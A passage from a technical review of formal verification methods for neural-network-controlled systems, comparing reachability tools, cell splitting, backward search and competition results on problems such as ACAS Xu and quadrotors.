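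The wrapping effect and the lost link between state and command have the same algebraic cause. A linear step multiplies the state by a matrix T. According to *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), the radius of the smallest enclosing box in coordinate i is then

rᵢ′ = Σⱼ |Tᵢⱼ| rⱼ.

This is exact for one step. Over several steps, a tool that draws a new box each time multiplies the matrices of absolute values, but the true set depends on the product of the original matrices, in which positive and negative entries can cancel. For example, two 45° rotations leave an upright square upright and the same size, but the tool's box doubles in width because it ignores the minus signs. In the one-dimensional example, the true factor is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, but the interval calculation gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If no matrix has negative entries, nothing can cancel, and each box is the smallest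 that contains the true set.

Tools limit the wrapping effect by waiting longer before they enclose sets in boxes. POLAR-Express stores each remainder together with the matrices that transform it as it works through the layers of a network, and converts the result into an interval only when necessary. Sidrane and colleagues replace the plant's nonlinear functions with piecewise linear bounds and link several time steps in one system of constraints. They keep this system manageable by combining it with explicitly computed sets.

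Zonotopes avoid the wrapping effect in principle, but each curved function adds generators. Tools limit the number of generators by merging some of them into a box, and *RAZeR* (2026) shows that repeated merging brings the wrapping effect back. The paper therefore evaluates merging methods by the error they cause over the whole run instead of at a single step.

### Fitting a polynomial to the whole set

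Tools that use polynomials usually take them from a Taylor series, which is very accurate near the centre of a set but can be very inaccurate towards its edges. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) replaces the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev polynomial, which fits the whole interval evenly. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10 gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the function's true range, compared with 30 million times for a Taylor polynomial of the same degree.

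Raising the degree of the Taylor polynomial improves the approximation only within a certain distance of its centre, where the series converges. Beyond that distance, extra terms make the error larger. This limit matters for controllers that use a sigmoid to blend two modes, such as gentle and strong damping. The distance shrinks as the transition between the modes gets sharper, and it is shortest when the polynomial is centred where the controller switches.

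Xie and Alanwar tested how this affects verdicts in six cases, changing only the polynomials. The state had to stay within ±3.2 for 100 steps and end within ±0.5. For an oscillator with variable damping and one with a sigmoid blend, the sets computed with Taylor polynomials diverged at steps 17 and 21, so the verdict was "unknown". With Chebyshev polynomials, both were proved safe. Three other cases were proved safe with either method, and a pendulum remained "unknown" with both, although none of 50,000 simulated runs violated these requirements. Plain intervals gave "unknown" in all six cases.

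For most of the systems, Chebyshev polynomials increased the largest initial set that the method could handle by 2 to 22 per cent in each direction, and for one family of network controllers by up to 67 per cent. If the plant's equations are polynomials, both methods give identical results. Xie and Alanwar attribute the remaining limit to the boxes that store the errors, so better polynomials alone would not remove it.

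### Cutting the state space into cells

Finite-state abstraction fixes the sets in advance instead of computing a new shape at every step. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, divide the state space into cells and use a network verifier to find every action the controller could choose somewhere in each cell. For each action, they compute the region the plant could reach from the cell in one step and count every cell that overlaps this region as a possible successor. This produces a finite graph of cells and transitions that a program can search completely.

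The finite model includes every real run, because each real step corresponds to one of its transitions. It also includes runs that the real loop cannot produce, because a path may enter a cell at one point and leave it from another. In the one-dimensional example, take the cell [0.6, 1]. Its commands lie between −0.5 and −0.3, so interval arithmetic gives a next state between 0.1 and 0.7. This range overlaps the cell, so the finite model allows the state to stay there forever. The real loop moves every state in the cell to between 0.3 and 0.5, which is outside it. If the tool splits the cell at 0.8, the computed ranges become [0.2, 0.5] for the lower half and [0.3, 0.6] for the upper half, so neither half has a transition to itself.

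Such false loops were the main obstacle in one of Julian and Kochenderfer's case studies. Their "mountain car" is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. They wanted to prove that it always reaches the top, but a false loop would let the car in the model stay on the slope forever. They therefore kept dividing every cell that could lead back to itself and ended up with 341,523 cells. Many were at low speeds and on a part of the slope where the engine can barely overcome gravity.

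With this grid, they proved that the car reaches the top from every starting state, even with a disturbance of up to a quarter of the maximum command. The result depended on finding every possible action in every cell. When they sampled 100 random points per cell instead of using a verifier, they missed one action in one cell, so the model would have left out a possible transition.

### When transitions have probabilities

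When a plant behaves randomly, some possible transitions may be extremely unlikely, so a verdict based only on what is possible may be too pessimistic. A Markov decision process assigns each transition a probability, given the current state and action. An interval Markov decision process gives lower and upper limits for this probability, which allows for uncertainty about the model.

Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, use such intervals for a system whose equations are unknown. They learn the equations from noisy data with Gaussian process regression, which gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. With an assumption about how smooth the system is, they derive an error bound that holds with a known probability. They then divide the state space into cells and compute lower and upper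 bounds on the probability of each transition between cells.

Checking this model gives every cell a lower and an upper limit for the probability of meeting the specification. If the specification requires a probability of at least 95 per cent, the cells fall into three sets:

- "Yes": the lower limit is at least 95 per cent, so every state in the cell meets the requirement.
- "No": the upper limit is below 95 per cent, so no state in the cell meets it.
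- "Possibly": the limits lie on either side of 95 per cent, for example at 40 and 99 per cent, so the analysis cannot decide.

Cells fall into the "possibly" set because of learning error or because of the division into cells. More data reduces the learning error. When Jackson and colleagues increased the data for a simple linear system from 100 to 500 and then 2,000 points, the "yes" and "no" sets grew. Yet some cells remained undecided even with the true equations, because of the division into cells. If a cell's predicted next states lie partly inside another cell and partly outside it, the probability of moving there could be anything from 0 to 1, and only smaller cells can resolve this.

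The undecided set can also grow with the time horizon. For a nonlinear system, Jackson and colleagues found a larger "possibly" set over unlimited time than over a single step, because both kinds of error spread from cell to cell. This analysis used a 128 by 128 grid, or 16,384 cells, and took 91.2 hours. At the same resolution, the cruise-control problem, with its six state variables, would require about 4.4 trillion cells.

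*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* applies a similar method to networks that tell an aircraft to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The aim is an upper limit on the probability of a near collision, meaning that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The method overestimates this probability in two ways:

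- Policy over-approximation: if the network could give several different instructions within a cell, the method assumes the worst one for the whole cell.
- Worst-case transitions: for each way the aircraft might respond, the method assumes that every state in the cell moves to the most dangerous cell that any of them could reach.

The study measured both effects in a simplified problem in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second. It varied only the division into cells and kept the networks and the aircraft model the same. The limits below apply to encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

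| Where the method divides cells | Number of cells | Checking time | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the network's instruction changes | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also where transitions differ greatly in risk | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Same, with a stricter threshold | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Same, with the strictest threshold | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
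| Also where instructions differ in risk | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

An upper limit of 1.0 is the probabilistic equivalent of "unknown", because every controller satisfies it. Most of the improvement came from reducing the worst-case transition error. Dividing cells further to reduce the policy error took four times as long and lowered the limit only slightly, possibly because the initial division had already removed most of that error.

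For the full problem, the method gave a limit of 0.0605 after about ten days of computing. Some of this reflects real risk within the model, in which the aircraft accelerates in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time after most instructions. Simulations showed a similar pattern of risk, with somewhat lower values.

### Inductive invariants

All these methods follow the loop through time, so errors can build up from one step to the next. An inductive invariant avoids this build-up. It is a safe region that contains the initial set and that the loop cannot leave.

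In the one-dimensional example, the interval [−1, 1] is such a region. The simple interval calculation cannot prove this for the whole interval in one pass, because it gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. The tool can prove it by treating the two halves separately. For x between 0 and 1, the command lies between −0.5 and 0, so the next state lies between −0.5 and 1. For x between −1 and 0, the next state lies between −1 and 0.5. Both ranges stay within [−1, 1], which proves the loop safe for all time. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the tool checks only one step and then discards the computed ranges, so their errors cannot grow.

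Zhou and Tripakis (2023) automate this check in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. For each piece of a proposed region, a network verifier computes a range of commands, and a general-purpose logic solver checks whether the plant could leave the region under those commands. If the result is inconclusive, the tool splits the piece into smaller ones and tries again. It keeps each range of commands with its piece, because a single range for the whole region would again pair states with commands the controller would not issue there.

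Zhou and Tripakis tested their tool on a two-dimensional maze in which a network steers an object towards a goal. The object starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7, and must stay within a rectangular safe area. They trained nine networks, with two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons each, and proposed the same rectangle, slightly smaller than the safe area, as an invariant for all of them. The tool proved the invariant for eight networks, taking about three seconds or less for each. When they gave the solver the network and plant together, it exceeded the one-hour limit for every network with 64 or more neurons per layer.

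Zhou and Tripakis also ran two set-propagation tools on the same controllers over 50 steps. NNV failed to prove safety for the networks with 40 and 512 neurons per layer, and JuliaReach failed for those with 512 and 1,024, because the computed sets extended beyond the safe area. The invariant had already proved all three controllers safe for all time, so the failures came entirely from over-approximation. Network size alone does not explain them, because NNV failed with 40 neurons per layer but succeeded with 1,024. Zhou and Tripakis did not set out to compare the tools systematically, and other settings might have changed some of these results.

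Inductive invariants also have a weakness, because someone has to propose a suitable region. For the network with 128 neurons per layer, the tool showed that the object could leave the proposed rectangle in one step from some state inside it. This does not mean the controller is unsafe, because the object may never reach that state from its starting area, and the rectangle is smaller than the safe area. NNV and JuliaReach both proved this controller safe over 50 steps without difficulty. A different region might work, but Zhou and Tripakis note that finding invariants automatically is undecidable in general.

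## What happens when the set of starting conditions is large?

The error of an over-approximation usually grows with the size of the initial set, so the usual remedy for an "unknown" verdict is to divide that set into smaller cells and analyse each one separately. If every cell is safe, the whole set is safe, because the cells cover it. If some cells stay "unknown", the tool can divide and analyse those again. This procedure is sound, but the number of cells can become too large for any computer to handle.

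### How many cells a proof needs

In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the state starts in [−1, 1], halves at every step and must stay within ±2. Interval arithmetic halves the centre of a cell at each step but multiplies its radius by 1.5. After k steps, the computed range of a cell with centre c and radius r therefore extends at most this far from zero:

0.5ᵏ|c| + 1.5ᵏr.

The tool proves the cell safe if this bound stays at or below 2 until the end of the horizon. For the whole interval, c is 0 and r is 1, and the proof fails at step 2. If the tool splits the interval in half, the two halves have c = ±0.5 and r = 0.5. The bound is 1.75 at step 3 and 2.56 at step 4, so the proof works for three steps.

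With n equal cells, each radius is 1/n. At step 10 the growth factor 1.5ᵏ is about 57.7, so a ten-step proof needs 29 cells. Each additional step multiplies the number of cells needed by about 1.5. A 20-step proof needs 1,663 cells, and a 50-step proof, which covers the horizon of the cruise-control problem, needs about 319 million.

Adding state variables raises the number of cells much faster. If a tool must split each variable into 29 ranges, two variables give 841 cells, and the six variables of the cruise-control problem give 29⁶, or about 595 million. At one second per cell, a single processor would take almost 19 years to check all six variables' cells. Many processors can share the work because the cells are independent, but one more variable at this resolution would multiply the work by 29.

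These figures come from a deliberately crude method. A tool that tracks how the command depends on the state needs only one cell in this example. For real plants and networks, even better methods leave some error, so most tools for large initial sets combine tighter bounds with splitting.

### Twelve days of computing for one aircraft system

The study of the aircraft collision avoidance system by Clavière and colleagues is the clearest published case of splitting on a large scale. The system, ACAS Xu, chooses one of five commands every second: keep the current heading, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The study makes several simplifying assumptions:

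- Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so only 5 of the system's 45 networks matter.
- The system's own aircraft flies at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600, and the intruder never turns.
- The own aircraft first detects the intruder at a distance of 8,000 feet, while flying straight.
- A collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other during the next 20 seconds, or before the intruder leaves the 8,000-foot circle again.

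Two numbers, the intruder's position on the circle and its heading, then describe the start of an encounter. Clavière and colleagues cut the circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet and the possible headings into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, which gave 198,764 cells. They could not have started with a single box, because a box around the whole circle also contains its centre, where the aircraft collide.

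The analysis of each cell also branches over time. If the states in a box could lead to several commands, the tool must follow them all. Five commands over 20 steps allow up to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences. Clavière and colleagues therefore kept at most five boxes at the start of each step. Whenever there were more, the tool merged the two closest boxes that had the same command into one box enclosing both. The merged box usually includes states that were in neither original box, so some "unknown" verdicts may come from this merging.

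When a cell failed, the tool halved it in both position coordinates and in heading, which gave eight smaller boxes. It did this at most twice, so an original cell could end up as 64 boxes. The coverage formula counts each box according to its share of the original cell:

c = (100 / K₀) × (n₀ + n₁/8 + n₂/64).

Here K₀ is 198,764, and n₀, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of boxes proved safe after zero, one and two rounds of splitting. Suppose the tool cannot prove a whole cell safe but can prove five of its eight parts safe. It splits the other three into 24 smaller boxes and proves 18 of them safe. The cell then contributes 5/8 + 18/64, or about 0.91 of a cell.

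The analysis took about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores and gave a coverage of 90.3 per cent. Because the tool split every failed cell twice, the remaining 9.7 per cent consists of about 1.2 million of the smallest cells. A third round of splitting would have turned these into nearly 10 million.

The formula measures the volume of boxes, which is not quite the same as the share of possible encounters. The starting positions form a thin curve. When the tool quarters a box around a slanted piece of this curve, two of the quarters contain almost none of it but count as much as the other two.

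Unproved boxes were most common where the intruder appeared ahead and to the left or right. Coverage there was around 75 per cent, compared with between 85 and 100 per cent elsewhere. Each 500-foot stretch of the circle took about 14 hours to check in these regions and roughly 17 minutes or less elsewhere. The results for left and right were nearly symmetrical, as the geometry would suggest.

Clavière and colleagues infer from this map that the most critical encounters come from the side, not from directly ahead. This is plausible, but a region can also be hard to verify because the networks switch between commands there, which makes the analysis branch more often. Only a search for counterexamples, which they leave to future work, could distinguish a dangerous region from one that is merely hard to analyse. They also suggest using the map to choose new training data or to decide when a more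 robust controller should take over.

Fixing the two speeds kept the problem small. Dividing each speed into ten ranges would have produced 100 times as many cells, and the same computer would have needed more than three years. *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques* (Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues, 2022), a later comparison of tools, helps explain the running time. One tool, NNV, spent 95 per cent of its time calculating the motion of the plant and 5 per cent on the networks. Every additional cell requires the motion to be calculated again, so faster network verification alone would save little time.

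The comparison also found that at least one tool could solve 97.3 per cent of its 225 test problems, which included ACAS Xu encounters. Each problem consisted of one chosen starting state with some uncertainty around it, and the problems together did not fill a continuous range, so this figure does not measure how much of such a range the tools could handle.

In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues took a similar approach and proved ten selected encounters safe. With one tool, they could vary the own aircraft's starting position by up to 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 feet in the other. The tool split a set whenever the networks might give different commands within it. The number of cases stayed manageable because smaller sets are less likely to need another split later. With a second tool, NNV, they varied the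 position by only 100 feet. In one encounter, in which the intruder approaches from behind, NNV ran out of memory when they varied both coordinates, so they varied only one.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran searched backward in time from all possible collisions to see whether any permitted start could lead to one. This helps because the set of collisions is much smaller than the set of starts. In their problem, the aircraft begin more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. Covering that range with 500-foot squares would take about 46,000 squares, but covering the collision zone takes only four.

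Rounding the state before it reaches the network helps too. All states in the same grid cell then produce the same command, and the verifier can find this command by running the network once. It does not need to calculate bounds for the neurons, so the method works for networks of any size or type. Each backward step has three parts:

1. Take a set of states and the command that was in force during the previous second. Calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. The motion is linear as long as the command stays the same, so this step adds no error.
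2. Run the networks on every rounded state in the earlier set, and keep only the states for which they give this command.
3. Repeat the process from the states that remain. If none remain, the collision cannot happen in the rounded system. If one lies beyond 60,760 feet, it is a permitted start, and the rounded system is unsafe.

If an unsafe start does not lead to a collision in the original system, the method makes the grid finer and tries again.

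The first attempt covered the full range of speeds, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the own aircraft and from 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. It also included encounters in which the aircraft start at different heights and converge. Bak and Tran rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, which divided the collisions into 1,267,200 cells. The search usually found a collision in the original system within a minute, long before examining every cell.

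Many, but not all, of the failures involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder. In one case the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second, and the aircraft collided at the end of a 159-second run. A few seconds before the collision, the command changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the intruder passed directly behind the own aircraft. At that moment, the number that describes the intruder's direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, so the network received a completely different input even though the real situation had barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

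The backward search also found failures at speeds that random simulation missed. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters between aircraft that start at different heights, and in the collisions the own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second. The backward search found a collision in which the own aircraft flew at 964 feet per second.

They then looked for conditions under which they could prove the rounded system safe. They succeeded by limiting the own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and using a finer grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The minimum speed could not be much lower, because the collision at 964 feet per second occurred in the original system.

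An earlier proof, for a simpler system related to ACAS Xu with smaller networks and fixed speeds, required checking 74 million cells and took 227 processor hours. With the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran needed 38,400 cells and 61 seconds, or about two hours of processor time if all 128 processors were busy. Part of the reduction comes from rounding, because the earlier method had to account for every command the network might give within a cell.

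These results do not settle the 9.7 per cent that Clavière and colleagues left open. The safety proof covers speeds of at least 1,000 feet per second for the own aircraft, whereas Clavière and colleagues assumed 700. The counterexamples begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, so the own aircraft may already be turning when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet. In Clavière and colleagues' study, it is still flying straight at that point. A backward search could look for collisions in the open part if it used speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second and stopped at 8,000 feet.

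### Splitting only where it helps

Clavière and colleagues used the same grid everywhere and split failed cells in all three directions. They suggest that a better method would find the variable with the most influence and split only along that one, creating two new cells instead of eight.

Splitting only the difficult regions also reduces computation. Suppose that three variables describe the initial set, and that a surface separates the configurations a tool can easily prove safe from the rest. Halving the width of every cell along each dimension creates eight times as many cells, but only about four times as many touch the surface. If the tool splits only those, each round takes about four times as much computation as the last, and the undecided volume near the surface falls by about half. Splitting cannot raise coverage to 100 per cent if the controller fails for some configurations,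 because the cells that contain them cannot be proved safe.

Simulations can help choose which cells to split. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) describes a method that simulates a sample of runs, then splits the cell whose computed set extends furthest beyond the simulated states, where over-approximation is probably greatest. A cell needs no more splitting once its computed set lies within the range of the simulated states. The samples only guide the search, so an unlucky sample can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

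The timing of the splits also matters. In the one-dimensional example, a ten-step proof took 29 cells because the tool made all its splits at the start. If it instead splits [−1, 1] at zero before every step and merges the two results afterwards, the computed range never leaves [−1, 1], as in the invariant proof. Ten steps then require 20 one-step calculations instead of 290.

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, automate both choices. They show that the width of a computed set depends on how strongly the loop pushes neighbouring states apart, how wide the cell was at the start, and how imprecise the bounds on the network are. Their algorithm follows each cell through part of a control period and estimates how wide the cell will be at the end. If the estimate exceeds a limit,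 the algorithm returns to the start of the period and splits the cell then.

The verifier can save time by reusing a cell's network bounds for the smaller cells it is split into. These bounds remain valid, although new ones might be tighter. On one benchmark, Harapanahalli and colleagues report 33 per cent better accuracy than earlier splitting methods, in a quarter of the time.

### Meeting in the middle

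Errors in forward analysis build up over time, so it has the most trouble near the end of the horizon. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) presents a strategy that replaces the last few forward steps with a backward analysis.

For a horizon of T steps, FABRIC goes forward for F steps from the initial set and backward for B steps from the unsafe set, where F + B = T. The backward part computes a set U that contains every state from which the loop could become unsafe within B steps. The loop is safe if two conditions hold:

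- None of the forward sets up to step F overlaps the unsafe set.
- The forward set at step F does not overlap U.

Any run that became unsafe after step F would have to be in U at step F, so the second condition rules it out. In one benchmark with a simple car model and 50 steps, the forward part covers 47 steps and the backward part only 3. Backward steps generally take more computation, because the tool has to find all the states that could have led to a given result, and a network can give the same output for many different inputs.

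The backward calculation also needs initial limits on where the earlier states can lie. FABRIC starts with the system's whole operating domain, which is usually far too large, and computes a box of possible earlier states. It then repeats the calculation within this box until the box hardly shrinks. Over five backward steps, this produced sets with less than 1/40 of the volume that an earlier tool computed for the car, and less than 1/2,900 for an aircraft model with six state variables. The aircraft reduction is so large partly because volume shrinks quickly in six dimensions, where shortening each side of a box by a factor of 3.8 is enough to achieve it. The earlier tool also often reached its time limit, which made its sets larger.

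FABRIC can also prove that the loop reaches a goal. The backward part computes a set of states that are certain to reach the goal, and the forward set at step F must lie entirely inside it. The table gives the times in seconds for the largest networks Akinwande and colleagues tested.

| Benchmark | Forward analysis alone, both properties | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
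|---|---|---|---|
| Moving cart, 20 steps | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Car, 50 steps | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Aircraft attitude, 10 steps | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

FABRIC was more than seven times as fast as forward analysis on the car problem when each property was checked separately. But FABRIC needs a separate run for each property, while forward analysis checks both in one. When both properties were checked, FABRIC was 3.7 times as fast on the car and took twice as long on the aircraft. On the cart, the backward analysis only added to the work. The user has to choose where to divide the horizon, and these tests did not search for the best choice.

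A backward analysis can also sort the initial states into safe, unsafe and "unknown" if it computes two sets. The outer set contains every state that could become unsafe, so any state outside it is safe. The inner set contains only states that are certain to become unsafe. States in the outer set but not the inner one are "unknown", and splitting reduces this region.

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes both sets together. It can split either the inputs or the possible ranges of individual neurons, and it chooses the split expected to shrink the gap most. Splitting ten neurons into three ranges each would normally create 3¹⁰, or 59,049, cases, but this scheme creates at most 21. The method works only for networks whose neurons compute a special kind of polynomial. Its largest closed-loop example is a simplified linear model of a running robot. Tests, rather than a proof, connect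 the results to the original simulation.

### Branch-and-bound for the whole loop

Branch-and-bound is a general method for problems with many cases. The program computes a bound for a whole group of cases and discards the group if the bound settles it. Otherwise, it splits the group and bounds each part. Network verifiers have used this method on single networks for years. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, introduces CLIPPER, a tool that extends the method to the full loop of network and plant.

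CLIPPER represents all control steps as one large calculation and computes linear bounds through it. If the bounds are inconclusive, it can split a neuron's range, usually into "on" and "off", or the range of a state variable in the initial state or at any later step. It uses the slope of the bound to estimate how much each split would help, then chooses the most promising one. It can process many of the resulting parts at once on a graphics processor.

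Akinwande and colleagues tested the value of later splits by comparing CLIPPER with a version that could split only the initial set, stopping both after 96 parts. Allowing later splits made the final sets 1.4 times smaller by volume for the car and 1.7 times smaller for the aircraft, but the calculations took 25 and 15 per cent longer, respectively. The gain is useful but modest, and later splits do not remove the exponential growth in the number of cells.

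CLIPPER's overall speed is a larger improvement. An older tool that describes the plant in a similar way took 3,941 seconds to verify the car problem, and CLIPPER took 79. For one of the cart problems, the time fell from 562 seconds to 0.7. These tests used discrete-time versions of 12 problems from the 2025 verification competition. Eight of the 12 specifications are true. CLIPPER proved six of them, and CORA, the next best tool, proved five.

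CLIPPER still stores the state at each step as a box, so it overestimates the set of states when that set rotates (the wrapping effect). This probably explains why CORA, which uses zonotopes, was faster on the car problem and on two navigation problems. None of the six tools in the comparison could verify the remaining two problems, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with only four.

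## How much does the verdict depend on the tool and the model?

CORA was one of the six tools that could not verify the quadrotor in tests by Akinwande and colleagues, yet it verified the same quadrotor in 33 seconds in the 2026 competition. Akinwande and colleagues ran all six tools themselves on a discrete-time version of the problem. In the competition, time is continuous and each tool's developers choose its settings. A verdict therefore depends on the tool, its settings and the model as well as the controller.

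### Four tools on the same problems

Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, all run on the same 64-core server. The competition is meant to show what existing tools can do, not to rank them. Its 12 problems give 23 instances, because some have several controllers or starting conditions. Eight of the instances come from one aircraft problem.

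| Tool | Instances with a result | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The tools attempted different sets of instances, so these counts are not success rates. JuliaReach also failed to verify a navigation instance that is missing from its results table.

The developers also recorded partial successes differently. CORA's 14 proofs include one for the pole on a cart, which covers only about 2.6 per cent (0.4⁴) of the initial set's original volume because all four sides were cut to 40 per cent. JuliaReach proved two problems for smaller initial sets, but its developers listed both as "unknown". By CORA's convention, JuliaReach would have 13 verified instances and no unknown ones.

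CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all have results for 16 of the instances, and their verdicts agree on 14. On each of the remaining two instances, one tool returned "unknown" and the others proved the system safe.

### Where one tool succeeded and another failed

The table shows the hardest instances, with the number of subsets where the developers split the initial set evenly.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
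|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s, 1,024 subsets | unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown, 6 s | verified, 67 s, 225 subsets | verified, 825 s, 72 subsets |
| Navigation, standard controller | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s, 640 subsets | not verified |
| Pole on a cart | verified for a smaller set, 227 s | unknown, 6 s | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 s | no result | unknown |

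The quadrotor has to climb to a given height and stay there, and six of its 12 state variables may start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. JuliaReach could verify the controller only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004. This range is 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, so the set has a trillionth of the original volume. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the controller works for the full set, as simulations had suggested.

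CORA was the tool that failed on the double pendulum, stopping after 6 seconds. It can also split initial sets, as it did on the navigation problem, where it ran for almost seven minutes. More splitting might have let it reach a verdict on the pendulum as well.

The type of method does not predict these results. Wang and colleagues class both CORA and JuliaReach as tools that compute ranges of states, but CORA succeeded on the quadrotor and failed on the double pendulum, while JuliaReach did the opposite.

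The verdict can also depend on the tool's settings. JuliaReach's developers chose an error tolerance for each problem, from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for the spacecraft. A user with a new controller would have to find suitable settings without knowing the correct verdict. Faster software helps mainly by allowing more splitting in the same time. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 to 14 minutes in a year, but Sasaki and colleagues found the verdicts of all four tools essentially unchanged from 2025.

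No tool has solved the docking problem, even though the plant is linear and has only four state variables. Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety requirement, which is nonlinear. The spacecraft's speed must never exceed

0.2 + 0.002054 × (distance to the target).

The initial set makes this harder, because it includes states very close to the limit. In the worst corner, the spacecraft is 70 units from the target along each axis and moves at 0.28 along each axis. Its speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so a 2 per cent error is enough for an "unknown" verdict at the start. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which raised the smallest margin below the limit from 0.007 to 0.205. The smaller set leaves out the starts nearest the limit, so it is not a fair sample of the original.

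The cart problem is also difficult because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, and each of these 500 control steps can add to the error.

All the controllers in the competition are small. Sasaki and colleagues report that none has more than five hidden layers, 12 inputs or about a thousand neurons. The results therefore do not show how the tools would perform on a controller that steers directly from camera images, which would have thousands of inputs.

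### Different models of the same system

Two tools can both be right and still give opposite verdicts if they analyse different models.

In the aircraft problem, the pilot's aircraft is descending towards another one about 130 feet below. A set of networks issues instructions to climb or descend, and the pilot may follow most of them with any of three accelerations. The safety requirement covers every choice of acceleration, but some tools cannot analyse them all. The organisers therefore also allow analyses in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

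For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach found the system safe if the pilot chooses the middle acceleration, but unsafe under the pessimistic assumption. JuliaReach analysed only the middle acceleration, so it reported "safe" even though a permitted choice by the pilot leads to a near collision from that start. Even the pessimistic assumption may not cover every case, because an acceleration that seems harmless now can change the networks' later instructions.

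immrax differs from the other tools in how it models the controller. Instead of holding each command until the next sample, it assumes continuous feedback, in which the command changes at every instant along with the state. This affected its verdict on the single pendulum, whose angle must be between 0 and 1 from half a second after the start until the end of the first second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the sampled controller achieves this. With continuous feedback, immrax found a run that misses the deadline.

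An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a state x changes at the rate u, the controller sets u = −2.4x, and x must fall from 1 to below 0.3 within half a second.

- With continuous feedback, x shrinks as e^(−2.4t) and reaches 0.301 after half a second, just too late.
- With a sample every 0.05 seconds, each held command multiplies x by 1 − 2.4 × 0.05 = 0.88. After ten periods x is 0.88¹⁰, or 0.279, which meets the deadline.

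The sampled controller is faster here because it holds each command while the state shrinks, so it pushes slightly harder than continuous feedback would. With a stronger controller, u = −50x, the result reverses: continuous feedback brings the state to zero almost at once, but the sampled controller multiplies it by −1.5 every period, so the state swings more and more widely. A "safe" verdict for continuous feedback therefore does not carry over to a sampled controller without a further argument.

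immrax's result on a second problem, the control of a rigid body's orientation, is unclear. Sasaki and colleagues mark it as falsified in their table but describe it as verified in the text. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, list this problem and the single pendulum as the two on which immrax's model led to different results. That favours the table, but it does not settle the question. The other three tools all proved the sampled version safe.

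Replacing continuous time with discrete steps can also change the answer. The competition's organisers derive discrete-time versions of their problems with the forward Euler formula, which assumes that the state's rate of change stays constant throughout each step:

x(k + 1) = x(k) + f(x(k)) Δt.

For a frictionless weight on a spring, with equations x′ = v and v′ = −x, the size of the real swing stays constant. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the formula multiplies the swing by √1.01 each time, so after 10 seconds it is 64 per cent too large. If the swing starts at 1 and the safety limit is 1.5, the continuous model is safe and the discrete one is unsafe. For other systems, the error may instead hide a real failure. Neither model contains all the behaviour of the other, so replacing the continuous model with the discrete one is not an abstraction in the sense used for safety proofs.

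### Errors in the plant model

Even the most faithful verifier proves something only about the equations it is given. Some of the competition's test problems differ greatly from any real machine. The equations for the two pendulums set the strength of gravity to 1 and friction to zero. The aeroplane has a mass of 1, and a single force term represents all aerodynamic effects.

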